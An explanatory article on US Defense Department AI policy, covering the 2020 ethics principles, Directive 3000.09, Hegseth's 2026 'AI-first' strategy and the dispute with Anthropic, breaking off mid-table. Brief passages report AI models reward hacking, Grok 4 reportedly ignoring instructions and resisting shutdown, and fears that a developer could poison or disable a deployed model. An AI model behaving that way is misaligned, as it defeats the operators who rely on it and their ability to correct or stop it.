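# The US Defense Department's "AI-first" policy under Pete Hegseth, 2025–2026

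## Pentagon AI policy before 2026: responsible AI and Hegseth's first year

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarizes the order as seven lead projects, wider access to data, more computing power and faster hiring. Earlier policy had treated speed and caution as parts of the same job. The change matters because commercial AI models are moving into military work, from paperwork to battle planning, and the Pentagon's rules determine much of what people must check before relying on those models.

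The older policy, called "responsible AI", is a set of principles, reviews and tests meant to keep military AI lawful, reliable and under human responsibility. It dates from Donald Trump's first term. In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months drafting them. They apply both in and out of combat, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020).

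### What the principles ask of a system

"Responsible" means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they develop, deploy and use AI, and are answerable for it. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gives the example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets. Somebody still has to judge what the software flags. The Defense Innovation Board's supporting paper, *AI Principles*, adds that commanders can carry that responsibility only if they have proper training and enough information about how the system behaves.

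The "equitable" principle commits the department to deliberate steps against unintended bias. The board worried mostly about bias in office work. Software that picks officers for promotion, for instance, may learn from past promotions that were skewed. The board wanted some bias in combat systems, since a targeting system should select enemy combatants over everyone else.

A "traceable" system is one whose data, design and methods the relevant staff can understand and audit. That could mean keeping records of where a dataset came from and how it was collected, and logs of who used the system and for what. A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within them throughout its life. Engineers who feed new data to a model in the field may in effect create a new model that the old test results don't cover. The board admitted that traditional test methods were insufficient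 for systems that keep learning.

"Governable" means that a system should be able to detect unintended consequences and that people should be able to disengage it or switch it off. The board's example is a system that detects it is outside the conditions it was built for, then halts or requests guidance from a human operator. The board did not call for an off switch that works at any moment. Some existing weapons without AI cannot be recalled after a certain point, and the board thought a stricter standard for AI might constrain the department.

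The adopted text is a little softer than the board's draft. The board wanted humans to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use, but the department left out "outcomes". It also changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize". Officials presented the principles as a competitive asset. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that the nation that put such principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

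### The 2022 Pathway and the office behind it

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway to turn the five principles into work for engineers and contract officers. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced it in *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). The plan contains 64 lines of effort under six headings: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. Each effort has a lead office, so the work fell to many parts of the Pentagon rather than to one ethics team.

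The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs department-wide AI, handled coordination. Hicks ordered its creation in December 2021. It merged four units: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer, and the team behind Advana, a data platform used across the department. The office writes AI and data policy, builds shared digital infrastructure, and spreads tools that have already proved effective somewhere in the military. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026.

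One product of the Pathway was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through finding and fixing gaps between their systems and the principles. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) notes that using the toolkit is voluntary. It also found that the office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials told the evaluators that the lack of a final charter had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. They attributed the delay to the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy. They did not cite ethics reviews, although later documents list responsible AI among the things that slow the military down.

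### Directive 3000.09

Weapons have a separate, older policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and Hicks approved the current version in January 2023. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), as the directive is titled, classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous. A missile that could attack any tank of a certain model would not be semi-autonomous, because a model is a class of targets rather than a specific group.

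Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that it addresses the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that it can stay within the time and area the commander intended. If a later change to the algorithms, mission or targets takes the weapon well outside what they approved, it needs both approvals again.

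Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, and select only equipment as targets, never people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
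- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

A lethal weapon that picks out people on its own therefore needs the review, but the directive does not ban it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that said it did, and adds that senior officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver, and to notify it within 30 days of any change to the directive.

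The 2023 revision tightened some rules and loosened others. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, reviewed the new text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He found a new requirement that weapons stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, which rules out fielding an autonomous weapon that roams without bounds. He also found that testing, which once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected, now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does, and that the military may now put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed ship without the special approval it used to need. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". That seems about right for the core of the policy, but less so for the exemptions.

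The core clause, worded the same in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". In practice, this requires training, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and a weapon that either ends the engagement or prompts the operator for more input when it cannot keep to the commander's intentions. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but no one has to steer it by hand or approve each target. The "appropriate" level of judgment may differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon.

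The directive does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the international debate over regulating autonomous weapons. Journalists often attribute the phrase to US policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), for example, refers to the Pentagon's "long-stated preference for meaningful human control". The difference between judgment and control matters in practice because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding to release a weapon into a certain area for an hour, even if nobody controls what it does after that.

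The vagueness is deliberate. US diplomats argued in 2016 that no single standard could fit every weapon, because the right level of judgment depends on factors such as how close civilians are and how the operator interacts with the machine, and because the technology keeps changing. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how they have kept to that position at the United Nations while several other states press for binding language on "judgment and control". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. Deveraux (2026) also criticizes the policy in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urging the department to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define what appropriate judgment means throughout an engagement.

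The current directive specifies which officials must sign and when, but lets those officials decide how much human judgment is enough. Its strength therefore depends a good deal on who holds those posts.

The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has a long record of using armed drones. It also excludes cyber tools and non-weapon systems, so a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports would come under the 2020 principles but not the directive.

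### Speed was already the policy

The Pentagon encouraged rapid adoption of AI alongside these policies. In November 2023, Hicks published a Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy, which replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. According to the Inspector General's summary, it called for rapid experimentation and a workforce skilled at bringing in commercial teams and tools. Defense One, though critical of Hegseth's 2026 strategy, acknowledges that the two strategies have much in common, including the push to quickly adopt commercial frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

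The 2023 strategy took a different view of safeguards. It argued that trust and testing help adoption, because people take up a tool more readily when they have reason to believe it works. The Defense Innovation Board had made much the same case in 2019, and had also proposed sorting uses by risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could be deployed quickly while immature or dangerous ones got closer scrutiny.

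### 2025: a new administration speeds up

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", in January 2025, the week Hegseth took office. It directed agencies to review policies made under President Biden's 2023 AI order and called for a national action plan. For some months, Pentagon officials spoke as if the department's existing approach needed little change. At a panel that spring, the Joint Staff's AI lead, Bianca Herlory, said that new White House guidance on AI fit the department's existing strategies, which combined innovation with rigorous safety and ethical standards (Shinego, *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security*).

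By mid-July the CDAO had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for a range of military missions. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while keeping its use secure and reliable.

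On August 14 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) from his own office to that of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) says the move was meant to carry out the Action Plan and help make the department "an AI-first enterprise", a phrase already in use five months before Hegseth's memo. Feinberg wanted research, engineering and deployment in one organization. He gave Michael 60 days to deliver a comprehensive AI strategy, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025).

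Shanahan, by now retired, thought the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called it risky unless the military services had already built enough momentum to do without a powerful central office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as "an effective demotion" and notes that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, had once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly felt that this arrangement weakened the unit, and Congress later had its director report directly to the secretary.

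Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the change had made AI "more prominent" and freed his staff from running their own business office. Mapes has an interest in saying so, but Shanahan's fear about the signal did not come true, since Hegseth put AI at the center of his agenda within five months. The move also made the CDAO's charter, which was only issued in November 2024, out of date. In August 2026 officials were still coordinating a new version that they expected to finish by April 2027, according to updates attached to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors.

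Trump's Executive Order 14347 of September 5, 2025, allows the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War, on the grounds that this older name shows a readiness to fight and win wars, not just to defend. The name is legally a secondary title. Statutes still refer to the Department of Defense, and only Congress can change that.

In a November 13 memo, Michael cut the department's list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy, and hypersonics. He wrote that the longer list "did not provide the focus that the threat environment of today requires", as quoted in the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025). The old list included "trusted AI and autonomy". The new list drops the word "trusted", though the change in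 label may not mean much.

Michael next planned to give users direct access to commercial AI for both office work and war, as he told Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*. On December 9, a day after that article, Hegseth announced the first part of the plan, GenAI.mil, an internal portal to commercial AI models. It launched with Google's Gemini, which all service members, civilian staff and contractors could immediately use for tasks such as research and writing documents. The portal is allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Hegseth told staff to start using it immediately and wrote that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day", as reported by Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. He promised that Gemini would be the first of several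 such tools.

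## January 2026: what the AI strategy memo orders and why

About a month after GenAI.mil launched, Hegseth issued a much broader set of orders. On January 12, 2026, at Starbase, the SpaceX launch site in Texas, he announced an AI strategy and two companion memos, all dated January 9. The strategy is a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Defense One counts it as the Pentagon's third strategy in four years for speeding up AI. It requires the military to become "AI-first". Hegseth wants staff to ask how they would have designed a procedure, or a way of fighting, if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild it that way rather than just add AI to existing work.

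Two companion memos reorganize the offices and data platform behind the strategy. In the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), Hegseth makes Emil Michael the department's only chief technology officer, replaces three coordinating councils with one group that Michael chairs, and puts him in charge of six organizations, including the CDAO and the research agency DARPA. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) splits the Advana data platform among three teams. One builds a War Data Platform that gives AI software standard access to data, one works toward a clean audit for fiscal 2028, and one handles the remaining applications. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026) attributes all three memos to Hegseth, but the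 Advana memo is on the deputy secretary's letterhead.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues in the strategy that military AI will remain a race for the foreseeable future, and that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using a model from months ago has fallen behind. He concludes that "speed wins" and that the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". This means measuring how fast the military adopts AI and removing whatever slows it down.

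He argued this at greater length at Starbase, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said the United States has the capital, the entrepreneurs and two decades of combat data, but none of that matters if bureaucracy suffocates it. Troops who wait a decade for the next perfect system fight with old equipment in the meantime. He added that a department that never accepts failure never learns. His argument is a fair objection to any review process that covers the harm of acting but not of waiting.

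The memo contains little evidence of a race. Hegseth names no rival country, gives no figures on foreign military AI, and writes that the United States already leads. A leader can still have good reason to hurry, but how much depends on how fast the others are catching up, which he doesn't estimate. He cites the memo's classified annex for further projects to accelerate, not as evidence of a race.

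Outside supporters of the strategy offer more evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded by China's military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned firms and defense institutes dominated, but many newer suppliers also won work. The institute concludes that the contest with China is mainly about adoption, and that the Pentagon has been better at inventing technology than at getting it into wide use. The contracts are decent evidence that China is buying military AI from a wide range of suppliers, but they don't show how much of it has reached combat units, how well it works, or which country is ahead.

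Supporters also point to current wars. In remarks on a George Washington University site, Michael contrasted the crude bombs of the war on terror with the battlefield in Ukraine, where an army needs very different weapons. The Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), an event with Michael and defense companies, started from the idea that the side that fields new tactics and technology first gains a compounding advantage. That idea supports fast adaptation in general more strongly than it supports a deadline for installing new chatbots.

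Hegseth's claim that commercial models improve within months is the easiest to accept, although he again gives no figures. But a model that is better overall may not be better at a particular military job, and some upgrades bring new faults. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two examples from 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were much more capable than earlier models, but also unusually prone to "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing what the developers wanted. Later models from both companies did this less.

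### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth never defines the phrase. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the objectives people intend, but at the Pentagon it often means getting offices to agree. The Advana memo, for instance, calls for "technical priority alignment" between the CDAO and the comptroller. At Starbase, Hegseth used the phrase right after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", which suggests he had offices in mind. CNAS takes him to mean AI models, a natural reading in a document about AI.

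The reading about offices is somewhat more likely. But the choice between readings matters less than it seems, because Hegseth is willing to proceed without the agreement of some offices that test and certify the models.

If he did mean models, the risks are harder to compare than he suggests. A system that is merely weak gets better as its developers improve it, but a misaligned one may get worse. CNAS gives the example of targeting software that has learned to pick the wrong targets. Making it more capable may just make it better at finding them. Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained a software agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in training had exposed the error. War tends to produce unfamiliar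 situations of this kind.

The best defense of Hegseth's approach is that use in the field reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. He wants developers to collect feedback from operators "within days not years" and release corrections quickly. This works when errors are easy to see and do little harm. Delay may well be the bigger risk for software that drafts routine documents, but that claim needs evidence when the software helps choose targets, and Hegseth offers none. He applies the same rule to both, whereas in 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed sorting uses by risk.

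Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had worried about the CDAO's move, does not oppose taking risks. He and Dumbacher wrote about Hegseth's wider changes to weapons buying in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, and warned that the bureaucratic obstacles that had defeated earlier reforms could defeat these too.

### Seven projects and the rules around them

Hegseth wants seven Pace-Setting Projects to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. Each has one accountable leader and must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael.

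- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite combat units with technology innovators to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up AI-based simulation and takes its name from the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.
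- **Project Grant** is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure".
- **GenAI.mil** gives about three million military and civilian personnel access to leading commercial models.
- **Enterprise Agents** produces a playbook for building and deploying AI agents in office work.

The Department of War's official announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, adds almost nothing to these descriptions. Breaking Defense guesses that Open Arsenal may involve rapidly updating weapons' software to counter newly discovered enemy technology, and finds Project Grant the most mysterious of the seven. GenAI.mil, the one project already running, previously handled only unclassified material. Hegseth wants its models available at every classification level.

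Every military department, combatant command and defense agency must also pick at least three projects of its own to follow these seven, and the CDAO ranks the follow-on projects by speed and impact. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers this forced copying the central part of the strategy because it could keep the seven from ending up as isolated pilots.

The CDAO must also arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which broadly supports the strategy, warns that the rule could deepen the military's dependence on a few frontier companies. Another order works against that dependence by requiring program managers to buy modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

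Michael sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" covers data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and certification, and authorizations to operate, the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network. He doesn't exempt safety rules from waiver or explain how the board's power relates to Directive 3000.09, a department policy with its own waiver procedure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends pairing every waiver with continuous evaluation and records that auditors can check, but the memo doesn't require either.

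Rules do get in the way of useful work, but breaking them can cause harm. At the Hudson Institute event, Joe Kochan, who runs a wireless technology consortium, said he had heard of units that strapped a Starlink satellite terminal to a vehicle to accomplish their mission. That alarmed people because it bypassed the military's cybersecurity. Kochan asked whether the department wanted troops to solve the problem or follow all the rules. The board will have to answer that question case by case.

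Hegseth's memo gives the CDAO power to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify itself to Michael within seven days, and Michael either fixes the problem or takes it to the deputy secretary. A 2021 memo already required data sharing, and Breaking Defense describes the new procedure as a way to enforce that requirement. In his speech, Hegseth went further than the memo and threatened to reassign or fire people and to withhold money from offices that refuse to comply. Wider sharing also gives spies and hackers more to steal, a risk that the Foreign Policy Research Institute lists first among its concerns about the strategy.

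The CDAO must measure how much people use each AI system and what it does for the mission, and those figures will mainly decide which systems the department funds and which it drops. Military exercises that lack meaningful AI face a budget review. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department now judges success by the rate of adoption, regardless of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for evidence of mission impact. But he doesn't ask for a measure of reliability, and usage is a poor guide to a product's value when he has told everyone to use it.

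| Due in 2026 | What the strategy requires |
|---|---|
| February 8 (30 days) | Each department, command and agency picks at least three follow-on projects; components deliver data catalogs to the CDAO; service chiefs and combatant commanders appoint AI integration leads |
| March 10 (60 days) | Components submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff |
| April 9 (90 days) | The CDAO sets benchmarks for model "objectivity" |
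| July 8 (180 days) | The acquisition under secretary puts "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| July 9 (six months) | Users give first demonstrations of the seven projects |

Many early doubts were about whether the plans would be carried out. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the reorganization looked "pretty good on paper" but that he was cynical about its execution, and asked which of the many offices a company with a good idea should approach. Mike Groen, his successor at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, agreed and looked forward to the department writing code instead of organization charts.

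Others were more hopeful. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Mike Brown, a former head of the Defense Innovation Unit, welcomed the "rational design". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute liked the idea of treating AI like electricity, which many systems need, instead of as a separate program. But he wanted to know how the military would check the accuracy of an AI system's results before relying on them.

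### The "Responsible AI" paragraph

Hegseth devotes one paragraph to responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and links such tuning to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. He also rules out models with usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".

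The memo orders the CDAO to write benchmarks for objectivity, make them a primary criterion for buying models, and bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, must put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) correctly reports that the contract order went to Duffey. Defense One mistakenly reported that it went to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

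Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, accepts that military AI must be factually accurate but doubts that anyone can define objectivity in 90 days. He asks what objectivity would mean for a model that assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. It's a good question, because two honest analysts may disagree on such judgments. Dalton also worries that "any lawful use" lets contractors do what they like with intelligence data. The memo doesn't support that reading, because the clause comes right after the complaint about vendors' restrictions and concerns what the military may do with a vendor's AI.

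Hegseth supplies no wording for the clause and doesn't specify who decides whether a disputed use is lawful. "Any" contract could include those already signed, such as the 2025 deals with the four frontier companies, but he doesn't address them separately. A contract clause also can't make a model answer a request that its developer has trained it to refuse. Hegseth addressed that problem in his speech, saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Holland & Knight suggests that vendors may need separate products for military and commercial customers.

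Michael later told Pirate Wires (2026) that he read the AI companies' contracts after taking over the portfolio in August 2025, and came to think that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had been "asleep". Fortune (2026) reports that he described the department's reliance on Anthropic as a shock. Both accounts date from March 2026, when he was already in open conflict with the company, so hindsight may have influenced them.

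### Old policy and new

The sharpest break with the 2020 principles is over bias. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," Hegseth said at Starbase. But the "equitable" principle addressed unintended bias, which is partly a problem of accuracy, so a serious test of objectivity should find some of the same faults.

"Responsible" AI used to mean that people exercise judgment and answer for what they do with AI. In the speech, Hegseth redefined it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, which leaves out human judgment. The memo does require accountable leaders, but they are accountable for delivering projects on time. In October 2024, Kathleen Hicks was still presenting the department as committed to leading the world in ethical policies for military AI (Olay, 2024, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible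 AI use*).

Under the "reliable" principle, testing was part of making a system trustworthy. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove blockers. Hegseth's innovation memo still endorses "continuous test and evaluation", but he seems to want more testing while people are using a system and less beforehand.

The strategy has no counterpart to the "governable" principle, under which people must be able to switch a system off. At Starbase, Hegseth announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil that month. This makes the omission a practical concern because, according to CNAS, Grok 4, released in July 2025, showed a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown. Most public criticism of Grok was about users making sexualized images of people, including children, without their consent. Bloomberg Government's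 *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) describes a global backlash over these images.

Defense One makes the most serious criticism of the new wording. It notes that Hegseth does not mention ethics, and argues that "any lawful use" replaces a higher standard for autonomy in war with the ordinary legal standard for force. Because he neither keeps nor rescinds the older preference for human control, commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. If legality is the only limit, the administration's ability to understand and follow the law becomes very important, and the article adds that a growing number of lawmakers doubt that ability, citing attacks on unarmed boats.

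The criticism goes too far in one respect, because a clause that stops a vendor from forbidding lawful uses does not repeal the department's own rules, which can be stricter than the law. Directive 3000.09 still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" whatever a contract with an AI company allows. The Nation (2026) similarly overstates the change when it describes a campaign to eliminate virtually all controls on new technology. But Hegseth also told his audience that the department would judge models by "this standard alone": accuracy, relevance to the mission and freedom from ideological limits on lawful uses. Staff who heard that could reasonably conclude that the older rules now mattered little.

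Those rules formally remained in force after the memo. Hegseth rescinds no policy by name and mentions neither the ethical principles nor the directive. The order to bring AI guidance into line could eventually change the rules, but some parts of the department kept using the older documents. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, published in April 2026, cites both the January strategy and the Pentagon's earlier Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy as its authority. On a web page promoting the Pace-Setting Projects, the CDAO still promises "secure and responsible" systems with people as the "ultimate decision-makers".

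## February to November 2026: the dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful use"

The "any lawful use" rule led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 its usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those two limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce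 them.

### From negotiation to ban

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of them. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded draft contract language by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it wanted one.

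Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it.

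Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even business unrelated to defense. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors.

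The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a news report based on the later appeals court opinion, gives March 6. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

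The 180 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the department finished the removal, though that looks doubtful. Lin temporarily blocked one designation and both social media orders on March 26, but the other designation stayed in force. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, the military was still using Claude at that point, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but government lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

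### What each side argued

Michael argued in his memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He said Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained in a later sworn statement that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operations. Still, a commander would have good reason to dislike a rule that made an urgent mission wait for the company's permission.

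Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports linking the episode to the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3. In those reports, Anthropic had voiced concern to Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

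Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use, and the government did not dispute this in Lin's court. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The record before Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or morality. The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a mission, but somewhat better evidence that the company might object to one.

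The department's argument applies even to a well-intentioned developer, because a developer trains its own judgments into each new model and nobody can fully inspect the result. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department can't evaluate them like physical hardware. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every vendor's models, and the Defense Department adds to the problem by insisting on the newest ones.

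Anthropic answered that once the department has installed Claude on its systems, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what users type. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it for use. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers said real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

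Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude is not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. For its limit on surveillance, it argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also opposes domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

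Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell replied in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said "is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. His statement is reassuring about the department's present intentions, but it doesn't address Anthropic's worry that some harmful surveillance may be legal. Directive 3000.09 also permits autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved.

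### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes and different wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
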